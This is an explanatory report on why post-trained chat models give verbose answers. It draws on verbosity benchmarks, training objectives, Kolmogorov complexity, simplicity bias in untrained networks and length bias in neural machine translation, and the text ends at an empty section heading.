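# Why post-trained language models write long answers: simplicity bias and training incentives

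## Simple functions, short answers and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies build chat assistants in two phases. They first train a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and all of this later training is called post-training. The resulting assistants tend to write long answers. Someone who asks for a fact often also gets background, a caveat and an offer of more help.

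Neural networks have a well-known simplicity bias, which is a tendency to represent or learn functions with short descriptions before complex ones, or instead of them. When a simple rule and a complex rule fit the training examples equally well, training usually finds the simple one. Many researchers think this is part of why networks with billions of adjustable weights work well on examples they have never seen. It isn't obvious how a process that favours simplicity produces assistants that give elaborate answers.

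*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) compares four assistants' answers when asked to name the largest planet in our solar system. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered only "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from 2025, also named Jupiter but wrote more. DeepSeek-V3.2 added the planet's diameter in two units, its mass, its composition and the Great Red Spot, then named Jupiter again in its last sentence.

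### Measuring unnecessary length

The longer replies contained no errors, but they were verbose, meaning they said more than the question needed. Verbosity is different from length, since a ten-page answer to a hard question may contain no excess. To measure verbosity, someone has to decide how much each question needs.

YapBench, a benchmark by Borisov and colleagues, pairs each of its 304 English prompts with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. The team shortened each answer until removing another token would have made it fail that standard, and rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. Sixty of the prompts are empty or ambiguous (a row of dots, "help", the number 42) and call for a brief request to clarify, or just "OK." Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one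 command.

An answer's YapScore is max(0, L − B), where L is its length in characters and B is the length of the minimal answer. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the minimal answer can be a single character, "0". A 147-character reply that also gives the temperature in Fahrenheit, mentions standard pressure and warns about impurities then scores 146. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median YapScores on the three groups of prompts, so each group counts equally regardless of size, and a few very long answers cannot dominate the result.

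The team tested 76 models and model settings without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product normally places before the user's question). GPT-3.5 Turbo came out briefest, with an index of 22.7 excess characters. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came last with 1,427, though with a wide margin of error of 487 either way. The middle of the table lies near 274 characters, or three to four lines of unrequested text. A few of the results from Borisov and colleagues, in median excess characters:

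| Model | YapIndex | Empty or ambiguous prompt | One fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 476.2 | 450 | 42.5 | 936 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

A model that is brief in one column can be wordy in another. GPT-5 is almost perfectly concise on factual questions but wordy when it has no information to work from. GPT-4o shows roughly the opposite pattern, giving short answers except when asked for a shell command. The cause of verbosity therefore does not behave like a single setting that developers have set too high.

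YapIndex also doesn't vary consistently with a model's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out working before it answers. YapBench counts only the final answer wherever the provider reports the working separately. Turning the mode on cut DeepSeek-V3.2's index from 426 to 215, raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800 and barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's. Newer models tend to have slightly higher indexes, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation across 57 models (a correlation of 0.21).

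Borisov and colleagues wrote YapBench's minimal answers themselves. They did not check whether the models' replies were correct, reasoning that nearly any assistant can handle such easy prompts. A model that was curt about everything would score very well, and the team plans a control set of questions that deserve detail. The bigger limitation for this report is that all 76 entries are finished assistants. Borisov and colleagues attribute the differences to post-training and the habits of the assistant role. That is plausible, but they had no base models for comparison, and the briefest model in the table was also post-trained.

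The score also leaves out the Markdown characters that produce headings, bullets and bold type, so it understates how elaborate some answers look. When asked for the Git command that displays the state of a working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the two-word command under a heading and followed it with a glossary, sample output and a list of variants. Models also write verbose code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites a result from *SlopCodeBench*, a 2026 benchmark in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark counts redundant code as verbosity, and by that measure the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python repositories. Kadam suspects that the training methods that lengthen prose also lengthen code, but notes that nobody had directly studied either method's effect on code quality.

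### How fast outputs are growing

Output length has grown much faster on harder questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recorded how many tokens each model wrote on several benchmarks. In 2025 it estimated that mean output was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and about fivefold for reasoning models, which wrote about eight times as much (reported in Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, 2026).

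On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 216 tokens per answer. GPT-4.1 averaged 797 in April 2025, roughly a doubling every year. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1 and averaged 7,607 at its high setting. The fivefold rate for reasoning models is less reliable than the other rate, because the reasoning models in the data all appeared within about seven months, from September 2024 to April 2025.

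The questions may well have needed much of this extra length. Accuracy on the same test rose from 31% for GPT-4 to 67% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for o3. But longer answers aren't always more accurate. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, used 1,043 tokens per question and got 26% right, while GPT-3.5 Turbo used 109 and got 27%. Guessing would give 25%. (These token counts are means, which can mislead because a few answers that loop until they hit a limit will raise the mean a lot.) YapBench's weak trend and Epoch AI's strong one are therefore compatible. Models have learned to write far more where working through a problem helps, but only slightly more on simple questions.

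Measurements from 2026 mostly concern the cost of long answers. Leavitt and colleagues at the data-curation company DatologyAI compared small models that process both images and text. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens per response over 20 evaluations, with an accuracy of 70.4%. A model of the same size that DatologyAI had trained on concise data averaged about 30 tokens, with an accuracy of 69.1%. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this result, but Qwen's responses were about 40 times as long for only 1.3 points more accuracy, so the finding would probably still hold if the company's figures were somewhat too favorable.

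The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the average number of output tokens per task in its test suite for the largest models. In September 2026, it found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though the price of reading cached input had fallen by 75%. Longer outputs could explain the increase, but cost per task also depends on prices and on how many steps a model takes, so it is a poor measure of answer length.

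### What each stage of training rewards

A model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token, to which it assigns some probability at every step. Each stage of training can affect length only by changing that probability directly or by changing the text that leads up to the token.

The first stage is next-token prediction. Developers feed the network web pages, books and code, and adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives to each token that came next. Formally, they minimise a loss, the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far). This loss has no term that favours long documents over short ones. It is lowest when the network's probabilities match the text, including how long a recipe or a forum reply usually runs.

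Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same formula to prompts paired with example answers written by people or other models. Developers usually count only the answer's tokens. This trains the model to imitate the examples, including their end-of-sequence tokens, so a model trained on 300-word answers will learn to stop after about 300 words.

After that, developers often turn to preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark for the one that a person or an AI judge preferred. The older way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. For each pair they minimise

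−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. The assistant then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the better-scoring ones more likely, in small steps. The quantity that PPO raises is the score minus a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the assistant's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. Length appears nowhere in these formulas. It can still come in through r, if the reward model has picked up length as a shortcut for quality.

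Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. For each answer it compares two probabilities, the one that the model in training gives to the whole answer and the one that a frozen reference model gives to it. If R is the logarithm of the first divided by the second, the loss is

−log σ( β · ( R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer) ) ),

with β setting how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. DPO therefore rewards a model for raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The model never writes anything during this training. It only adjusts the probabilities of answers that already exist.

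The newest of these stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the result. A correct answer typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers less likely.

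This stage of training rewards correct answers, however much or little the model writes to reach them. Models tend to write more. In a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes models learning to split problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies, all of which takes tokens.

So none of the usual objectives contains a term for length. In the first two stages, the model learns to match the length of its training data, and the later stages can reward length unintentionally. Developers sometimes add an explicit penalty or bonus for length, but length can change without one.

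### Short descriptions and short texts

Whether long answers go against a bias towards simplicity depends on what "simple" means. The standard definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces the object x and then halts. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another.

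The string "ab" repeated 500 times has 1,000 characters, but the 15-character Python program `print("ab"*500)` produces it. A string of 20 random letters is one-fiftieth as long but needs a longer program, because the obvious one has to spell out every letter between quotation marks, which takes 29 characters in total.

A better encoding helps with the random letters, but only up to a point. There are 26 to the power of 20 such strings, or about 2 to the power of 94, so it takes about 94 bits to pick one out. Cleverness can't get around this for most of them. Fewer than 2 to the power of 84 programs are shorter than 84 bits, which is too few to cover even one string in a thousand. (Lucky exceptions exist, such as 20 copies of the letter "a".)

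No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the string, far below a billion bits long, so the string's complexity could not exceed a billion bits. In practice, researchers approximate K from above, often by running a file compressor on the string and measuring the output.

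That definition distinguishes three quantities that people tend to confuse: the length of an answer, the complexity of the answer as a string (how far it could be compressed), and the complexity of the function from prompts to answers (the length of the shortest program that would reply to every possible prompt as the model does). Simplicity bias, in the sense that matters for learning, concerns the complexity of the function, while YapBench measures the length of the answers.

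There is a link between the function and the complexity of its outputs. If f is the function and x a prompt, "run f on x" is already a description of the answer, so

K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + a small constant.

(For a model that samples its tokens at random, the right side must also include the random choices.) A simple function with a short prompt can therefore only give a compressible answer. The inequality doesn't limit the answer's length, since editing the number in print("ab"*500) can make the output a million characters longer while barely changing the program. In a real assistant, even the limit on complexity is loose, because K(f) has to cover all the information stored in the model, including chemistry and French verbs. Length does limit complexity, though, because a very short text can't be complex.

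Two models can differ greatly in output length even when their functions are about equally complex. If a toy model gave its end-of-sequence token a probability of 1 in 100 at every step, its outputs would average 100 tokens. Changing that one number to 1 in 1,000 would raise the average to 1,000 tokens and leave the function about as complex as before. Real models don't stop at a constant rate, but their output length can also change a lot while their weights stay the same. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens when a user switches on extended thinking.

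A simple rule of style can also produce long outputs. "Add a summary and three caveats to every answer" takes one line to state and treats every prompt alike. "Say as much as this question needs" is also one line in English, but following it requires working out how hard the question is, what the reader already knows and which details would change what the reader does next. The second rule may well be the more complex function, though its outputs would often be shorter.

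This argument isn't based on measurements, and there are reasons to be careful with it. The first rule is no longer so simple if the three caveats have to suit the question. A base model has probably already learned a lot about how difficult questions are, so the second rule might need only a small addition. The rule "answer in one word" is also about as simple as a rule can be, and it produces very short answers. The example therefore shows only that a simple function can have long outputs, not that simplicity favours them or that the rule a network actually learns resembles either of the first two rules.

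### Conflict, or two different objects

Simplicity bias and the tendency to write long answers may conflict. Perhaps the bias applies to the text a model writes as well as the function it learns, as experiments on randomly initialised networks might suggest, and post-training has to overcome it. If so, answers should gradually lengthen while training rewards length and shorten when that reward stops. It should also be easier to train a model to be terse than to elaborate.

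On the other reading, training has no bias against long answers to overcome, because simplicity bias applies to the functions a network learns rather than the strings it produces. Length would then follow the example answers and the rewards, with no special resistance to longer answers. Simplicity bias could even help answers grow. "Longer is better" is about as simple a rule as a network could extract from people's preferences, so a network biased towards simple rules might find it early.

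Telling the two readings apart requires experiments that change one stage of training, or one ingredient of a stage, and keep the rest fixed. Studying finished assistants isn't enough, because several stages have shaped each of them.

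## Randomly initialised networks and the strings they prefer

Before training a neural network, engineers set each weight at random, drawing it from a simple distribution such as a bell curve centred on zero. An untrained network has seen no data, so if it favours simple functions, the cause must be its architecture (how its units connect and what each one computes) or the distribution of its weights. Experiments on untrained networks can therefore isolate one source of simplicity bias.

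### Counting functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. Many different weight settings produce the same function, and the researchers wanted to know what share of all possible settings produces each function.

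Their tiny network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs can take 128 combinations, so listing the network's output for each one gives a string of 128 zeros and ones that completely describes the function it computes. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The team drew all the weights at random, recorded the resulting string and repeated the process up to ten billion times. A function's probability, P(f), is the fraction of draws that produced its string.

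Some strings came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, even 100 million draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common function is a tenth as likely as the most common one. The fitted curve gives the most common function about 1% of all draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

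They then plotted each function's probability against its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure based on the method behind common file compressors. A Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads a string from left to right and stores each new pattern in a dictionary, so a string full of repeats needs few entries. The function that always outputs 0 is a row of 128 zeros, about the simplest string possible. "Copy the first input" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which is nearly as simple. Most of the 2^128 strings have no pattern that would shorten the dictionary, so they score near the maximum. Every function that came up often had low complexity.

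The plot also respected a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had derived for a much wider class of maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

Here K̃ is the measured complexity, a stand-in for the true Kolmogorov complexity K. The constants a and b depend on the network but are the same for every function it can compute. The argument for the bound is that likely functions have short descriptions. If the map from weights to functions is simple, a short program can compute the probability of each function and assign shorter codes to likelier ones. With an efficient scheme, the code for f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The program and the code together describe f completely, so K(f) can exceed log₂(1/P(f)) by at most a constant. Rearranging gives an upper limit on P(f) that halves with each extra bit of complexity.

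The bound doesn't prove that networks are biased, because a map that gave all 2^128 functions the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. It is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved that the simplest neural network, the perceptron, has such a bias. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Let t be the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1. If there are n inputs and the weights are as likely to be negative as positive, t is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

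An example with two inputs, whose weights have sizes 3 and 2, shows why. If both weights are positive, three of the four input combinations give a total above zero. With +3 and −2, two combinations do. With −3 and +2, only one does, and with both negative, none does. The four choices of signs are equally likely and each gives a different count, so every count from zero to three is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues showed that the possible counts are also equally likely with any number of inputs.

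An even spread over t is a strong bias over functions, because very few functions have an extreme t. With seven inputs, t = 0 has a probability of 1/128, and one function, "always 0", gets all of it. For t = 1, seven functions share the same 1/128, and for t = 64 a great many do. The bias is therefore towards lopsided functions, which give nearly the same answer to everything. The 2019 paper also proved that, in very wide networks, the bias grows with each added layer of ReLU units. (A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The units in the 2018 experiment were of this kind.)

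### How strong the bias has to be

A mild preference for simple functions would not be enough to make a random network likely to compute one, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and the network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the network is about a thousand times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity near zero.

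Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that ordinary networks are close to the point where the factors cancel. To test whether this matters for learning, they needed a network whose simplicity bias they could weaken. Changing the spread of the starting weights has little effect on ReLU networks. But networks of tanh units, which follow an S-shaped curve, enter a "chaotic" regime with weaker simplicity bias when their starting weights are widely spread.

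The team trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than a coin flip on the test inputs. When the target was simple, networks with the usual spread of weights made far fewer errors than those with a spread eight times as wide. Yet even the networks with the wider spread gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. Both groups did badly on very complex targets. Simplicity bias is therefore useful when the target is simple, and its strength has to be nearly right.

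### The parts that produce it

Not all architectures have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to many kinds of network with two inputs and plotted each network's outputs as a greyscale picture. A simple function makes a smooth picture, while a complex one makes a picture that looks like static. ReLU networks almost always gave smooth pictures, whatever their depth and however large their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units gave busier pictures with more layers or larger weights. The number of units per layer made no difference.

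Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are also common components, and both pushed networks towards simplicity. Multiplying internal values together, as a transformer's attention layers do, pushed them towards complexity. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, contain components of both kinds. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce low-complexity sequences, and that changing the components changes how complex the sequences are.

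Networks do better on some tasks with less of the bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an outer training loop design the shape of a network's units for each dataset, starting from either a ReLU or a flat line. For classifying images, the gains were tiny, and the search that began with a ReLU ended at a shape close to one that engineers already use. For predicting numbers and handling data in tables, the new units helped clearly, and the resulting functions were more complex. On 16 table datasets, they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which had often done better. Transformers can also have too much of the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn from noisy examples, cites other 2026 work in which researchers could construct noisy datasets that transformers failed to learn because their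 bias toward simple functions was so strong. The study extends that work to other architectures.

Engineers therefore set the strength of the bias when they choose components, usually without meaning to. But none of these tasks involved writing text, so they are weak evidence of what bias is best for an assistant.

### Random language models

The experiments closest to text generation are in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024). They used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with both trained and random weights. The models generated sequences of ten tokens using only two different tokens, which can stand for 0 and 1. A sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. In a million sequences from randomly initialised models, simple sequences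 were exponentially more common than complex ones. Language models are known for repeating themselves, and this experiment shows that some of that tendency exists before training.

The team also generated 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each model. Sequences from a uniform random source, the equivalent of fair coin flips, had an average complexity of 98.36. The models' averages were:

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights |
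|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues correctly stress that all six averages are below that of the coin flips, with p-values of practically zero. But with 100,000 samples even a difference of 0.36 is easy to detect, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. The untrained network accounts for about 1% of the drop from coin flips to the trained model for GPT-2 Base, and less for the two larger models, with training on text accounting for the rest.

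The measure may partly explain this result. A sequence of 99 zeros and a final 1 scores 100, the same as pure noise, because no shorter block generates it. A finer measure might detect more order in the untrained models' output. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained language models get most of their bias towards simple strings from their architecture.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, but only in trained form. They wrote small formulas using addition, multiplication and integer division, and computed the number sequence that each one generates. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The preference for simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in the smallest.

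In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the length of the sequences. GPT-2 wrote exactly 10 or 100 tokens, and GPT-3 evaluated sequences cut to 30 digits. They fixed the length because every further token multiplies a sequence's probability by a number below one, so a long sequence would look unlikely merely because it is long. But the models never had the option of stopping, and experiments that compare strings of equal length can't reveal a preference for short ones.

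### Gradient descent

A network's bias could also come from the way it learns. Training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. In principle, one could instead draw random weights until some set fit every training example. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the average number of draws would be 1/p, where p is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. Since simple functions take up a large share of the possible weights, a simple target might need only a few draws.

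Networks found in this way can also do well on new examples, at least when the training data contain no errors, according to research that *Deep lifts* (2026) reviews. In the seven-input experiments of 2025, Mingard and colleagues needed only the probabilities under random weights and how well functions of each complexity fit the data to predict which levels of complexity gradient descent would reach. In small networks, gradient descent seems to add little to a bias that the architecture already has.

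Large language models may depend on more than a bias towards simplicity. An early version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) attributed much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases well beyond simplicity. The published 2025 version names the optimiser as their likely source, but neither version tests the idea.

Gradient descent clearly imposes an order on what networks learn. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) collect the main results in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to study how models develop during training. Image classifiers first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how features vary together, and only later the finer statistics. Language models of different sizes and architectures go through a similar sequence. Very early in training, their predictions reflect how common each token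 is overall, then soon afterwards which token tends to follow which, then patterns of three tokens, and so on. Networks also tend to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add that the amount of data determines when a complex feature is worth learning.

A model can learn simple patterns first without preferring them permanently. If it starts with token frequencies, it will move beyond them when more training data and time reward something better. This kind of simplicity bias therefore affects models early in training or when training is short, and post-training is usually much shorter than pretraining.

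### Simplicity learned from data

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may just learn whatever patterns are disproportionately common in their training data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, favours patterns with simple descriptions. This can't explain the results for untrained networks, which haven't learned from any data. It fits the GPT-2 figures much better, where the trained weights made nearly all the difference.

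Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) directly tested the role of data in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by training small transformers on sequences of symbols from two kinds of random process. In an order-1 process, the next symbol depends only on the last one, while in an order-3 process it depends on the last three. Any order-1 process is also an order-3 process in which two of the three symbols have no effect, so an order-1 sequence is compatible with both explanations. Transformers trained on an even mixture used the simpler explanation when it was enough and the more complex one when it wasn't, based on the prompt alone and with no change to their weights.

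Ideal statistical reasoning would lead to the same choice. For a sequence X of T symbols from an alphabet of size V, the evidence for order s is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (how well order s fits X) − ½ · V^s · (V − 1) · log T.

The second term penalises flexibility. With two possible symbols and a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalty is 5.7 for order 1 and 22.8 for order 3. If both explanations fit about equally well, the simpler one is favoured by more than a million to one.

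The team then trained transformers only on order-3 sequences. Given an order-1 sequence, these models still used the three-symbol statistics and showed no preference for the simpler explanation. The same happened in a second set-up based on linear regression. The type of architecture was the same throughout, so the preference for simpler explanations must have depended on the training data including simple cases.

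The result also illustrates that a transformer can easily learn a simple function without preferring simple explanations. "Always use the last three symbols" is arguably a simpler function than "work out how many symbols matter, then use that many", yet the transformers that learned the first rule were the ones that did not prefer simple explanations.

Deora and colleagues found the same preference in GPT-4, a post-trained model. They gave it examples that each fitted two rules, one copying the first bit of a string and the other taking a majority vote of three other bits. GPT-4's answers to new cases mostly followed the copying rule. GPT-4 had already been through every stage of training, so the test can't show which source the preference came from.

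### Predictions about length

None of these experiments measured when a model stops. Deora and colleagues came closest, in a test with artificial grammars that included an end-of-string symbol. But their simple and complex grammars had the same rule for ending a string and differed only in which pairs of letters they allowed.

An untrained language model isn't biased towards short answers. GPT-2 chooses from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, only one of which ends the text. If random weights spread the probability evenly, the model would write about 50,000 tokens of gibberish on average before stopping. That length comes from the size of the vocabulary, not from a bias towards simplicity.

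If a model's preference for simple strings did extend to texts of every length, however, each text would have a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The most likely individual texts would be very short, but the total probability of all texts with exactly n characters would be roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. Because even large numbers have short programs, this total would shrink only slightly faster than 1/n, so slowly that the average length would be infinite. Such a model would mostly write very short texts and very occasionally an enormous one. Assistants instead tend to add a few unrequested lines to a simple answer.

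The order-of-learning results don't favour short answers either, because even at the simplest stage of learning, a model takes its average length from the data. At that stage it has learned only how common each token is. If the training documents average 500 tokens, the end-of-sequence token makes up one token in 500, so the model will stop with that probability at every step. Its texts will be nonsense, but they will already average 500 tokens. Later training can teach it which texts should be short and which long.

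The evidence supports the prediction that, among texts of the same length, a language model should favour repetitive and formulaic ones, which could make a long answer easier to produce than its length suggests. The evidence is also consistent with a network quickly learning a simple rule such as "longer is better", but it doesn't show whether the network would learn that rule faster or slower than "be brief".

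Even these predictions need some caution, because post-training starts from a base model, not from random weights. The relevant quantity is how much post-training has to add to the base model, which the probabilities of functions under random weights don't measure. Evidence about length has to come from trained models that can end their own outputs, and some of the earliest came from machine translation systems.

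## Translation models that preferred to say nothing

Neural machine translation systems learn from sentences paired with human translations, using the same next-token loss as language models. The systems described here had no preference training afterwards, so their outputs show how likelihood training alone affects length. Researchers can also use human translations of the same sentences as a benchmark for output length.

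### Wider searches, shorter translations

A trained model gives every possible translation a probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Decoding turns these probabilities into one text. For years, the usual aim was to output the most probable translation. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so it can miss a better sentence that begins with a less likely word. Beam search looks further by keeping several partial translations at once, and the number it keeps is the beam size. Researchers kept finding that a larger beam made translations shorter and worse, even though searching further should help.

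Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the two problems were the same problem. A translation's log-probability can only fall as it gets longer. In one of their examples, a sentence about British rowers, the empty translation (just an end-of-sequence token) has a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by the third step. The empty translation still ranks only 622nd at the first step, so beam search discards it unless the beam is very large.

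Their remedy was to add a fixed reward γ for each token:

score = log p(translation) + γ · (number of tokens).

They tuned γ on about a thousand sentences, raising it when outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowering it when they were longer. The Russian-to-English results are below. The length ratio is the output's length divided by the human translation's, and BLEU measures the overlap between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

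| Beam size | Length ratio, no reward | BLEU, no reward | Length ratio, with reward | BLEU, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 24.9 | 0.98 | 26.5 |
| 150 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 0.98 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.7 | 1.02 | 25.7 |

With a beam size of 1,000 and no reward, 37.3% of the outputs were empty. The best reward value, γ, depended on the beam size, and at a beam size of 10 it ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 across language pairs. At that beam size, the English-to-French system's outputs were already slightly too long without any reward. No single value would therefore have suited every combination of model and search.

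### Searching for the most probable translation

Even a beam of 1,000 can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search that finds it. Listing every translation is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more outputs of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. But because extra tokens only lower the probability, a program can abandon a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete translation found so far. Beam search supplies the first complete translation for this comparison.

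They used this search to find a standard transformer's most probable German translation of each of the 2,169 English sentences in a 2015 news test set. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Overall, these translations had a length ratio of 0.06 and a BLEU score of 2.1. Beam search with a beam of 10 produced no empty translations, got the average length right and scored 30.3. It failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and the system worked largely because of these failures.

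For three other models, the most probable translation was empty for 47.7%, 41.2% and 25.8% of sentences. The model with the best translations had the lowest rate, which suggests that better training helps. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

Forbidding empty outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still only 30% to 50% as long. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0 on the 48% of sentences where exact search finished in reasonable time. The model was good at ranking translations of the same length, but not translations of different lengths.

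### One model, several lengths

A toy model shows how the most probable output can be empty even when most outputs are not. Suppose that at every step the model has a 5% chance of stopping, and that if it continues, it picks one of five tokens with equal probability. The empty string then has a probability of 5%, which is higher than that of any other string. Any particular one-token string has a probability of 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.95%, and any particular ten-token string has a probability of about 3 in a billion.

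Yet if the model samples, drawing each token at random according to its probability, 95% of its outputs will contain at least one token, and the average output will be 19 tokens long. Each long string is improbable, but there are very many of them. The roughly 19 trillion strings of exactly 19 tokens have a combined probability of 1.9%.

Greedy decoding gives a third result. At each step, any one of the five tokens has an overall probability of 19%, which beats the 5% for stopping, so greedy decoding never stops. Many chat systems also let developers set a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the toy model's chance of stopping from 5% to about 1.4%. With the same weights, the output length is:

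| Decoding method | Length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Most probable string | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 19 on average |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 72 on average |
| Greedy | Unlimited |

Real models are less extreme, because their probability of stopping rises sharply once a sentence is complete. At that point, a low temperature can make stopping more likely, not less. But the gap between the most probable output and the typical one is still large. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in which a model translates a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. Exact search showed that the empty translation has a log-probability of −7.91, while the best 12-token translation, a fluent sentence, has −9.60. The empty translation is therefore about five times as probable as the fluent one, but sampling would produce it only about once in 2,700 attempts.

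The same thing happens with word choice. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the most likely word has a probability of 45% at each step. Sampling would pick the most likely word at all 20 steps only about once in 8.6 million attempts, even though no other sequence of 20 words is more probable.

### Open-ended tasks

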